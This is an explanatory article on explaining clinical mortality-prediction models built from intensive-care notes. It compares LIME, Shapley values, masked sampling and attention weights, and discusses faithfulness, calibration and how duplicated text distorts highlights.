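# Highlighting clinical notes to explain mortality predictions to clinicians

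## Predicting death from clinical notes, and what an explanation is for

Mortality prediction in medicine means estimating how likely a patient is to die during a hospital stay or within a set period, such as 30 days. Intensive care units have long used severity scores for this, such as APACHE and SAPS, which assign points for abnormal measurements. Newer systems learn from the records of past patients, and some use the free-text notes that nurses and doctors write. A model that outputs the probability of an event such as death is called a risk model.

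A clinician who sees only a probability has nothing to check, so developers often add an explanation. For each piece of the note, they compute an attribution, a number measuring how much that piece raised or lowered the prediction. They then highlight the passages with the largest attributions by coloring them.

### From a stack of notes to one number

Most of the research draws on MIMIC, a set of public, de-identified datasets from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes intensive care records from 2001 to 2012, which include care providers' notes, vital signs, laboratory values and survival. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor, which also includes free text. According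 to *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026), that text consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports, with no nursing or physician progress notes, so studies of bedside notes still rely on records that end in 2012.

*Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission* (Mahbub, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) uses the usual set-up. The study took 33,740 adults from MIMIC-III and combined all of each patient's notes from the first 24 hours, 3.8 on average, into a single document. The notes came from 14 categories, including nursing, radiology, nutrition and social work. The model used that document to predict whether the patient would still be alive at a later date, from 48 hours to 30 days after admission. The study excluded patients who died within the first 24 hours.

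Mahbub and colleagues left out discharge summaries because they record whether the patient died. Filtering notes by timestamp is not enough to exclude these summaries. In MIMIC-IV, Ismukhamedova and colleagues found 1,211 intensive care stays with a discharge summary dated to the first six hours, but hospital staff had filed 98.6% of those summaries later. About 35% of these patients died, against 12% overall. In *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data*, Falcone, Forestiero and colleagues (2026) include discharge summaries in their model's input for what they call retrospective prediction. Such a model cannot be used on patients who are still in the hospital. Discharge summaries are appropriate input only for predicting death after discharge.

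The length of the window is a compromise. Forty-eight hours of notes contain more information than six, but by the 48-hour mark the staff have made many of the decisions that a prediction could have informed, and the record increasingly reflects the treatment they chose.

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and can take only a limited number. Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction*, cut each patient's notes at 512 tokens. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, allowed 8,192. Mahbub and colleagues estimated that covering most patients' first-day notes takes at least 2,000. With a limit of 512, much of the record never reaches the model, and a paragraph may not be highlighted simply because it came after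 the cutoff.

The model outputs a probability of death between 0 and 1. The most common proposal is to use it for triage. Bakumenko and colleagues imagine a ranked list on the unit's dashboard, where a high estimate prompts a nurse or a rapid-response team to review the patient. Another use is palliative care referral. *Improving palliative care with deep learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes a model at Stanford that ran every night over all admitted patients and notified the palliative care team of those predicted to die within 3 to 12 months. (The model used diagnosis, procedure and prescription codes, but not notes.) Hospitals also use mortality estimates for benchmarking, which compares a unit's deaths with the number expected given how sick its patients were. Benchmarking requires estimates that are right on average, so explaining a single case adds little. Highlights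 are more useful for triage and referral, where a clinician considers one patient's estimate.

### What the text adds to the monitors

In *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), the intensive care physicians Martin-Loeches and Cai list information that clinical notes record and monitors do not: how hard a patient is working to breathe, how the skin looks, whether the illness seems reversible, and how much treatment is still proportionate. It is harder to say how much of this information improves a prediction.

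The standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Reducing nursing notes to a single score for positive or negative tone improves predictions only slightly. In the largest intensive care study that Martin-Loeches and Cai review, with 27,477 patients, adding tone to a model built on a severity score raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.819. Models that use the words themselves do better, but how much they add depends heavily on the baseline they are compared with.

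| Study | Text and window | Notes alone | Structured data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Nursing, physician and radiology notes, first 24 hours | 0.727 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Bakumenko and colleagues | All timed notes, first 48 hours | 0.876 | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| Ismukhamedova and colleagues | Radiology reports, first 6 hours | – | 0.897 | No measurable gain |

The gap between 0.727 and 0.876 for notes alone has several likely causes. Bakumenko and colleagues used a longer window and far more text. They also trained the whole language model on the task, whereas Ruan and colleagues kept its core fixed. Fixing the core lowered the score by 0.045 in Bakumenko and colleagues' comparison, so the difference in training explains only part of the gap.

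Notes also seem most useful when there are few structured data. Bakumenko and colleagues' comparison model had 17 bedside variables, while Ismukhamedova and colleagues' had 1,587 features, and only a fifth of the latter's patients had a radiology report in time. Clinicians routinely copy blood pressures and laboratory results into their notes, so some of what the text contributes is probably physiological data.

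How well a model predicts death from notes depends as much on the outcome chosen as on the input. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model on single notes from MIMIC-IV for several tasks. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 for death within 30 days but only 0.62 to 0.64 for death in hospital.

### Good ranking, wrong numbers

About one in ten patients in the usual intensive care datasets dies (11% in Bakumenko and colleagues' test set and 11.8% in Ruan and colleagues' cohort). A model that predicted survival for everyone would therefore be right nearly nine times in ten, which is why researchers distrust plain accuracy. The AUROC is also limited because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

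Risk calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk of death die. Bakumenko and colleagues' system combines one model for vital signs with another for notes. When both models predicted low risk, the average prediction was 4.4% and 3.8% of patients died. When both predicted high risk, the average prediction was 67.4% and 66.9% died. The notes model alone was initially poorly calibrated and overconfident at the high end of predicted risk. Remapping its outputs to observed death rates largely corrected this and barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.876 to 0.873.

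A model can rank patients well by risk and still predict far too many deaths. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models, with no training on the task, the discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked who would die within 90 days. The models ranked patients well, with a mean AUROC of 0.858 for the smaller model and 0.871 for the larger. But the smaller model predicted death for 36% of patients under one wording of the question and 69% under another, while only 16% died.

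Wang and colleagues complain that most work on language models for clinical risk gives little attention to calibration. This neglect matters most for the patients at highest risk. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found that calibration looked reassuring on average, but that risk was over-predicted by up to 17 percentage points in the highest-risk tenth of patients. Clinicians are also most likely to open the explanations for these patients.

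### A marked note

Here is an invented nursing note from the second day of an intensive care stay. The model estimates a 34% risk of death in hospital. Bold passages raised the estimate and italic passages lowered it.

> 71-year-old woman with pneumonia. **Difficult to rouse** since 02:00. Chest film shows **worsening opacification** at right base. Rhythm *NSR*. Norepinephrine *weaned* overnight. Pupils equal. **Family meeting** this afternoon. Daughter at bedside.

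(NSR is normal sinus rhythm, and norepinephrine is a drug that supports blood pressure.) The marks resemble real ones. Bakumenko and colleagues give "opacification" and "poor prognosis" as examples of wording that raised the predicted risk, and "nsr" and "transfer to step-down" as examples that lowered it. Google's much-discussed 2018 case study displayed a patient's record in a similar way.

A clinician may be tempted to read the highlighted note as if a colleague had reasoned that the worsening lungs and drowsiness are cause for concern overall, even though the heart is steady. The unmarked sentences then seem not to have affected the prediction, and 34% seems believable because the reasons are good.

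The highlights don't justify any of this. "Worsening" might raise the estimate wherever it appears, including in "no worsening". Martin-Loeches and Cai observe that mentions of family meetings or treatment limits follow from a decision the team has already made, so a prediction based on them repeats the clinicians' own judgment. Much of the 34% might also come from a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the data without reflecting the patient's illness. One possible shortcut is the length of the note, which highlighting words can't show. The highlights also don't show whether the model is well calibrated. Adding the same amount to every patient's underlying score can leave the highlights unchanged while making all the probabilities wrong.

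### Describing, checking, persuading

People want different things from the same display. Developers want a description of the model. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language models, mentions debugging and finding flaws in the training data. Clinicians want help spotting when the model is wrong. Whoever bought the system wants clinicians to use it, which makes persuasion a third aim, though it is seldom stated. Persuasion is also the easiest of the three to achieve by accident. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence from outside medicine that people may trust a model's decision simply because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains.

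Most of the field now uses the terms faithfulness and plausibility as set out by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Lyu and colleagues give an extreme case of each without the other. A printout of all the model's weights, the millions of learned numbers that produce its output, would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. The opposite case is to ask users which features they would rely on themselves, then present their answer as the model's explanation. On an intensive care unit, that would mean having the consultants mark up the note and showing them their own marks. They would approve of nearly all the marks, even though none of them came from the model.

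An odd-looking highlight is therefore ambiguous. If "the" or a nurse's signature is highlighted, the model may depend on it, or the explanation may be wrong about the model. Reading the note more closely won't show which is true. A sensible-looking highlight is ambiguous in the same way, but few people question it.

A display can help users without being faithful to the model, so usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what drove the prediction.

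They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simple enough to read must leave out part of what the model does, so a critic can always find a case where the two differ. In practice, a method should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

For the clinician, the goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Some authors call this calibrated trust, which is unrelated to risk calibration. The most worrying failure is overreliance, or following the model when it is wrong. A display that merely makes clinicians agree with the model more often will increase agreement with both its correct and incorrect predictions, so researchers have to look separately at the cases where the model errs.

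If a patient with a predicted 20% risk of death dies, the model has not necessarily made a mistake, because one in five such patients is expected to die. A clinician can hope to catch an error only when the estimate is based on something she knows to be false or out of date. Suppose the word "metastatic" is highlighted to explain a high estimate, but this morning's biopsy came back benign. If the highlight is faithful, that word raised the estimate, and she has good reason to discount the estimate. But if the estimate was really based on the patient's failing kidneys, the highlight is unfaithful and she would be discounting a correct warning.

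## Finding important passages by removing text

The most direct way to compute an attribution is to delete part of the note, run the risk model again and measure how much the predicted risk changes. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works even on a commercial product that a hospital cannot inspect. The methods differ in how much text they delete at a time and how they turn the changes in predicted risk into a score for each passage.

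An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. A note says "unresponsive" in the night nurse's entry and again in the morning entry. The model estimates a 0.60 risk of death if at least one mention remains and 0.20 if neither does. The finding therefore accounts for 0.40 of the estimate, and a clinician would expect to see it highlighted.

### Removing one piece at a time

The basic method deletes one word, phrase or sentence, reruns the model, and subtracts the new estimate of the patient's risk of death from the original. If deleting "family meeting" lowers the estimate from 0.34 to 0.29, the phrase gets an attribution of 0.05. Scoring every sentence in a 200-sentence note takes 201 runs, one for each deletion and one for the intact note.

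This method misses both mentions of "unresponsive." Deleting either one leaves the estimate at 0.60 because the other remains, so each scores 0. Neither would be highlighted, although together they account for two-thirds of the estimate.

The method makes the opposite mistake when words matter only in combination. Suppose the estimated risk is 0.60 when a note contains both "difficult" and "rouse", and 0.20 otherwise. Deleting either word lowers the estimate by 0.40, so the two scores add up to 0.80, which is more than the whole estimate. Both mistakes happen because the method tests each piece only by removing it from an otherwise complete note. The alternatives test each piece in many partly deleted notes.

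### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the best-known alternative, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, as a way to explain any classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a document:

1. It lists the distinct words in the document.
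2. It picks at random how many words to delete, then which ones, and deletes every occurrence of each. By default it makes 5,000 damaged copies this way.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the estimates.
4. It weights each copy by its similarity to the original. Under the default setting, a copy missing 10% of the distinct words has a weight of 0.98, a copy missing half has 0.50, and a copy missing 90% has 0.02.
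5. It fits a linear model that predicts the estimate from which words are present, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting for more. Each word's coefficient is its attribution.

In symbols, LIME chooses the coefficients β to minimize

$$\sum_i \pi_i \Big(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

where f(x_i) is the model's estimate for damaged copy i, π_i is that copy's weight, and z_ij is 1 if copy i still contains word j and 0 if it doesn't. The display usually shows only the words with the largest coefficients.

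LIME relies on a complicated model behaving roughly like a simple sum for texts similar to a given note. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, and suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and telling the user. They also show how LIME can help developers. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) applies the same method to a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes.

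LIME deletes both mentions of "unresponsive" together, so it measures the full drop and gives the word a coefficient of 0.40. This works only because the two entries use the same word. If the morning entry said "comatose" instead, LIME would treat the two words as separate features. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas would then give each a coefficient of about 0.20, assuming a long note and equal weights for all copies.

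Scoring every occurrence together also has a cost: "no" gets one score for everything the note rules out.

The weights in step 4 are another weak point. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance. In one of their tests, changing this setting turned a word's attribution from negative to positive. On a marked-up note, the same word would switch from being shown as lowering the patient's predicted risk to being shown as raising it.

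### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a note, imagine starting with a blank page and adding the pieces back one at a time in random order, recording how much the estimate changes as each arrives. A piece's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

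F is the full set of n pieces, S is any group of pieces without piece i, and f(S) is the estimate for a note containing only S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

The two mentions of "unresponsive" can be added in only two orders. Whichever is added first raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.60, and the other doesn't change it. Each mention comes first in one of the two orders, so each is credited with half of the 0.40 increase, or 0.20.

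The two values add up to 0.40, the whole effect of the finding. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the estimate for the full note and the estimate for the blank one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that they are the only way to write a prediction as a sum of contributions that has this property and two others: absent pieces get a value of zero, and a piece's value can't go down if the model changes so that the piece contributes more. LIME's coefficients aren't guaranteed to have all three properties, because its weights are a rule of thumb.

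The guarantee is expensive. Exact values need the model's estimate for every possible subset of the note, which means 1,024 versions for 10 sentences and more than a billion for 30. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample. The usual tool for text is Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built by keeping LIME's procedure and replacing its weights with ones that make the coefficients approach the Shapley values. (They also adapted DeepLIFT, a method that works from inside a neural network, for the same purpose.)

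### The Masked Sampling Procedure

LIME and Kernel SHAP usually score single words, and a long record has thousands. In *Extend and Explain* (2022), Stremmel, Hill and colleagues designed the Masked Sampling Procedure for a model that reads up to 32,768 tokens. The procedure scores short passages and has two main settings, the block size B and the masking probability P.

The procedure splits the note into blocks of B tokens, masks each block with probability P by replacing it with a placeholder, and runs the model on the result. It repeats the masking and the model run many times. A block's score is the difference between the model's average estimate when the block was visible and when it was masked. Stremmel and colleagues used blocks of 10 tokens and a P of 0.1, so 1,000 runs masked each block about 100 times. A longer note doesn't need more runs, although each run takes longer.

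One high-scoring block read "lovenox bridge nstemi o n admission the patient had elevated". NSTEMI is a type of heart attack, and masking the block lowered the probability of the matching diagnosis by 0.42. The blocks do not follow sentence boundaries.

Each block also gets a p-value. The procedure resamples the recorded scores to estimate the average effect of randomly chosen blocks, and the p-value is the share of these resampled averages that exceed the block's own. A low p-value means only that the block affected the model's prediction more than blocks usually do. The typical discharge summary in the study had about 1,430 tokens, or 143 blocks, so around seven blocks would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if none stood out.

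In the "unresponsive" note, masking one mention changes the estimate only if the procedure also masks the other in the same run. That happens with probability P, so each mention scores 0.4P. The study set P to 0.1, so each score is 0.04, a tenth of the finding's real effect.

### What copied text does to the scores

Clinical notes can mention a finding more than twice. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. Many risk models, including Mahbub and colleagues', also take several notes as input at once, so the input can contain both the original sentence and its copies.

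The same calculation works for any number of copies, as long as one remaining copy is enough to keep the risk at 0.60. The table shows the score for each copy.

| Copies of the finding | Removing one copy | Shapley value | Random masking, P = 0.1 | Random masking, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.00004 | 0.025 |

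Suppose the display highlights anything above 0.10, and the note also mentions kidney failure once, with an attribution of 0.12. If "unresponsive" appears five times, every method in the table highlights the kidney failure but not the coma, even though the coma contributes more than three times as much to the estimate. A clinician would reasonably conclude that the coma had not affected the estimate. This example is simplified, and in real models a second mention will often change the estimate a little. But the findings that staff carry forward from note to note are often the ones they consider important, so the error is likely to affect important passages.

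A developer can get around this problem by finding the copies and masking them all together, which recovers the full 0.40. Stremmel and colleagues also score pairs of blocks. Masking both mentions lowers the estimate by 0.40, while the two separate scores add up to only 0.08. The gap shows that the model can use either mention when the other is masked. In 15 discharge summaries, they found many pairs whose joint effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects, and the two blocks were often hundreds of tokens apart. Scoring pairs took 10,000 runs per document, and it would still miss a passage with five copies, because masking two leaves three for the model to use.

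### A blind review of 1,200 passages

Stremmel and colleagues tested whether their procedure finds passages that make sense to clinicians. The model predicted which of 50 common diagnosis and procedure codes applied to a MIMIC discharge summary, rather than predicting mortality. They compared their procedure with Sampling and Occlusion, an earlier technique that masks one block at a time while a language model rewrites the words around it. Two clinicians each rated the same 400 passages from each method, plus 400 random ones, as informative or uninformative for the code in question, without knowing how each had been chosen.

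| Method | First clinician | Second clinician | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Sampling, P = 0.1 | 72 of 400 (18.0%) | 75 of 400 (18.8%) | 0.89 hours |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 41 of 400 (10.3%) | 45 of 400 (11.3%) | 17.81 hours |
| Random passages | 7 of 400 (1.8%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | – |

The clinicians agreed on 96% of the passages. Masked Sampling clearly beat the older method, but more than four in five of its passages still looked uninformative, even though all of them had ranked among the top five for their code. If these passages were highlighted in a real note, most would seem pointless to the reader.

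The comparison is also weaker than it looks in the table because the two methods ran on different sets of 20 discharge summaries, so differences between the notes could explain some of the gap. The paper's headline claim of a hundredfold speed-up holds only at a P of 0.5, where the mean run time was 0.18 hours. At 0.1, the setting used for the clinicians' review, the procedure was about 20 times faster but still took 53 minutes, which is a long wait at the bedside.

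The review measured plausibility, not faithfulness. Its results could be quite different for mortality. A discharge summary often names the diagnosis, so a reviewer can check whether "pneumonia" supports a pneumonia code. But no phrase establishes whether a patient will die, so a reviewer would accept almost any sign of serious illness as a reason.

Stremmel and colleagues chose P in a smaller review, in which one clinician judged 117 passages at each setting. The clinician found 30% of the passages informative at P = 0.1, 22% at 0.5 and 9% at 0.9. The researchers suggest that masking less text isolates each block's effect better. But the method also does worst with copied text when P is low.

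### Notes that nobody would write

All of these methods give the model text unlike its training data. Randomly deleting words from "no worsening, weaned off oxygen" can leave "worsening, oxygen", which means the opposite. The change in the estimate then combines the effect of losing information with the effect of strange or reversed text.

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) show how a model that predicts long hospital stays scores notes with missing words. They wrote a short artificial note about a woman with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 versions with words deleted. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 of a long stay, including one that began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes" and had lost most of its clinical content. The paper doesn't report the score for the intact note, so it is hard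 to say how much of this confidence was misplaced. If the intact note scored about as high, the deleted words may not have mattered.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a model's output on inputs with text removed depends partly on the model's prior tendencies, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that erasing or masking important words often pushed inputs outside the range one language model normally handles. The inputs stayed within that range when a second model replaced the words instead.

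That suggests filling the gaps with fluent text. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a language model do this while leaving the other words unchanged. With only 20 rewrites per text, their method's word rankings agreed more closely than LIME's with the words people had marked as important. On film-review sentences, the chance that a marked word outranked an unmarked one was 0.681, 34% higher than with LIME. Agreement with human marks again measures plausibility, and the test covered only 150 short, non-clinical texts.

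With fluent replacement, the attribution depends on which word the language model picks. In a clinical note, replacing "unresponsive" with "alert" will change the estimate far more than replacing it with "drowsy". Half of the rewrites in LIME-LLM are also meant to flip the prediction. The language model's associations between symptoms and danger could therefore influence an explanation meant to describe the risk model.

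### Different highlights on every run

LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on random samples, so two runs on the same note can highlight different words. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured this for Kernel SHAP on restaurant and business reviews in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. With 200 damaged copies per review, a common choice, two runs shared on average 1.1 of their top five words. The overlap rose to 2.5 words with 2,000 copies and 3.7 with 8,000, but each explanation with 8,000 copies took two minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

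Stability got worse as texts got longer, and the decline was already visible at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of short phrases that might matter in a longer text, which means a fixed number of samples tests each phrase less often. They didn't test clinical notes, but a first-day record of 2,000 tokens should be much harder than a review.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients converge given enough samples, but the number of samples needed to guarantee this grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words in the document. Doubling the distinct words multiplies it by about 500. This is a worst-case bound, and LIME may well need far fewer samples in practice. However, their tests used documents with a few dozen distinct words, and the default of 5,000 samples suits documents of that size.

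Fixing the random seed makes the same highlights appear every time, but they are no more accurate than those from any other run. Yang and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the Shapley values directly, which takes under 50 milliseconds per text and involves no sampling. Developers would have to train a new one for every risk model, and the predicted values would have errors of their own.

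How much the computing time matters depends on the use. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) estimates that explaining 137,778 mortality predictions from MIMIC-IV would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME, for models that read measurements over time rather than notes. That is roughly 8 and 2 seconds per prediction, which is tolerable when a doctor opens one chart but awkward for a system that updates every patient's estimate each hour. The guide advises against both methods for deep clinical models because faster methods that use the model's internals were also more faithful.

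### LIME on long discharge summaries

The closest tests of LIME on real hospital text concern length of stay. Miok and colleagues took 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV and trained a model to predict whether each stay was longer than the median. They looked at LIME's top 10 words for 20 of the summaries.

Removing the first one or two words usually reduced the model's confidence sharply. Removing more words after the third or fourth barely changed it. A display that colors all 10 words would therefore mostly color words with almost no influence.

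Many of the most frequent words in these lists also looked meaningless, including numbers, "and", "Your", and the underscores that MIMIC puts in place of names and dates. Filtering out such items left words like "pain", "blood" and "ureteral", which look much more sensible. But the filtering also removed "no", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence in a clinical note. Miok and colleagues also warn that LIME's results can change between runs, though they infer this from its random sampling and didn't measure it.

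In *TT-XAI*, an earlier paper from the same group, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) try to fix the problem by deciding in advance which words LIME may delete. They use one program to pick up to 512 key phrases from each summary and another to find medical terms such as drug names, and LIME then deletes only those. To compare this restricted version with ordinary LIME, they removed the top-ranked words step by step and tracked the model's confidence. A lower average means that the method found words the model depended on. The restricted version averaged 0.668 and ordinary LIME 0.742. The result is promising, but the test covered only 20 cases, all of which the model had classified correctly.

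The restriction also limits what an explanation can contain. If the model relies on underscores or on a stock phrase in the discharge instructions, restricted LIME can't show it, because it never deletes that text. The highlights will look medically sensible even when the model's reasons aren't. They may also miss negation, because the key-phrase program ignores words shorter than three letters, so "no" can't qualify on its own.

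One experiment in the same paper avoids the first of these problems. The researchers trained the model on the key phrases alone, so it had no other text to rely on, and its accuracy rose from 64% to 74% with inputs of 512 tokens. They caution that extracting keywords can lose subtle context. A model given only the word "fever" can't determine whether the note said the patient had one.

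## Reading importance from inside the model

Measuring importance by deleting text requires running the risk model hundreds or thousands of times on incomplete notes. A developer with access to the model's internals can avoid most of these runs by using numbers computed from the intact note. The two main sources are attention weights, which many language models already compute, and gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input.

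### What an attention weight measures

A neural network for text turns each token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, which also reflects the surrounding words. An attention layer gives every hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states. The model then computes the risk from that sum:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad h = \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad \text{risk} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

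Here s_t is a score the layer computes for token t, a_t is the token's attention weight, h_t is its hidden state, θ is a set of learned numbers, and σ converts any number into a probability. The formula omits a constant term. The attention weights are all positive and add up to 1. To make a highlight, the developer gives tokens with larger weights a darker color. Much of the method's appeal is that it takes no extra computation.

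Each token adds a_t × (θ · h_t) to the score used to compute the risk, so its effect depends on both its weight, a_t, and the second factor, θ · h_t. Suppose "daughter" has a weight of 0.7 and "unresponsive" has a weight of 0.3, but the second factor is 0.1 for "daughter" and 4 for "unresponsive". "Daughter" then adds 0.07 to the score and "unresponsive" adds 1.2. The display would color "daughter" more than twice as strongly, although "unresponsive" contributes about 17 times as much.

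Attention weights also have no sign, so a display can't use them to separate wording that raised the predicted risk from wording that lowered it. Because the weights must add up to 1, some words will stand out even in an unremarkable note.

Hidden states can also cause the wrong word to be highlighted. Recurrent networks, the standard design when this debate began, process a note word by word and carry a memory of earlier words in a hidden state. The hidden state at "bedside" can therefore contain information about "unresponsive" from earlier in the sentence, so the highlight may fall on "bedside" instead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued similarly in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that attention weights give an incomplete picture, because a token can also influence the output through the network's memory.

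### "Attention is not Explanation" and the reply

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights, mainly in recurrent networks, on tasks that included film reviews, news articles and two sets of MIMIC discharge summaries. One set was for recognizing diabetes and the other for telling acute from chronic anemia.

They first compared the weights with two other measures of importance, gradients and the effect of removing each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On the MIMIC tasks, the average τ was between 0.38 and 0.47. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia. That fits the idea that agreement was low because the hidden states mix words together.

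Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping everything else in the model fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. They concluded that showing "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading. Patients whom the model classified as diabetic were an exception. A few words identify diabetes almost by themselves, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

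In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison of rankings but not the experiments with altered weights. They argued that a trained model computes its attention weights with a component that learned alongside the rest, so weights inserted by hand don't come from any model that exists. They also pointed out that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

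They ran several tests. In one, they forced the model to weight all words equally, to see whether it needed attention. It didn't for the news articles, so they dropped those datasets because they couldn't settle the question. For diabetes, equal weights lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct.) In another test, they retrained the model from different random starting points. The weights for patients without diabetes already varied a great deal between these runs, which made the differences that Jain and Wallace found less striking.

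They also trained an adversary, a complete model meant to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. It succeeded on all four remaining datasets, although its weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple model that processed every word in isolation, and measured how well it predicted the diagnosis.

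| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes (F1) | Anemia (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights were clearly more useful than the adversary's for diabetes, but not for anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that trained attention captures some information about which words matter. But a word can be informative about diabetes without having determined the original model's output, so the test is better evidence that attention finds relevant words than that it faithfully explains the model's predictions.

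The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They added that their adversary's results should caution anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation. A clinician deciding whether to overrule a risk estimate needs a faithful explanation, and neither paper gives much reason to trust that attention provides one.

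### Mortality models built to show their attention

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the experiments on models that predicted death within a year from MIMIC-III notes. Attention raised the AUROC of a recurrent network from 0.74 to 0.83, though logistic regression on word counts reached 0.82. The attention weights were no better as explanations than in the original experiments. The average τ between the weights and gradients was about 0.34, compared with 0.76 for a simpler network, and in most cases very different weights gave the same prediction.

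In a new experiment, the researchers replaced the learned weights with ones taken from the logistic regression. The AUROC fell only to 0.80, even though the two sets of weights could differ considerably. Displays based on the two sets would have emphasized quite different words, despite the models' similar accuracy.

Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Prediction of Adverse Outcomes Using Clinical Notes*, still used attention, but in a convolutional network that processes one to three neighboring words at a time. The network's representation of a highlighted phrase therefore can't contain information from elsewhere in the note. This removes the problem of mixed hidden states but not the others, and Jain and colleagues had found interchangeable weights in convolutional networks too.

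The model used up to 8,000 tokens of notes, written before the patient left intensive care, to predict death later in the hospital stay or within 30 days. Adding attention to explain the predictions left its AUROC about the same, between 0.85 and 0.87. For each patient, a word cloud showed the ten phrases with the largest weights.

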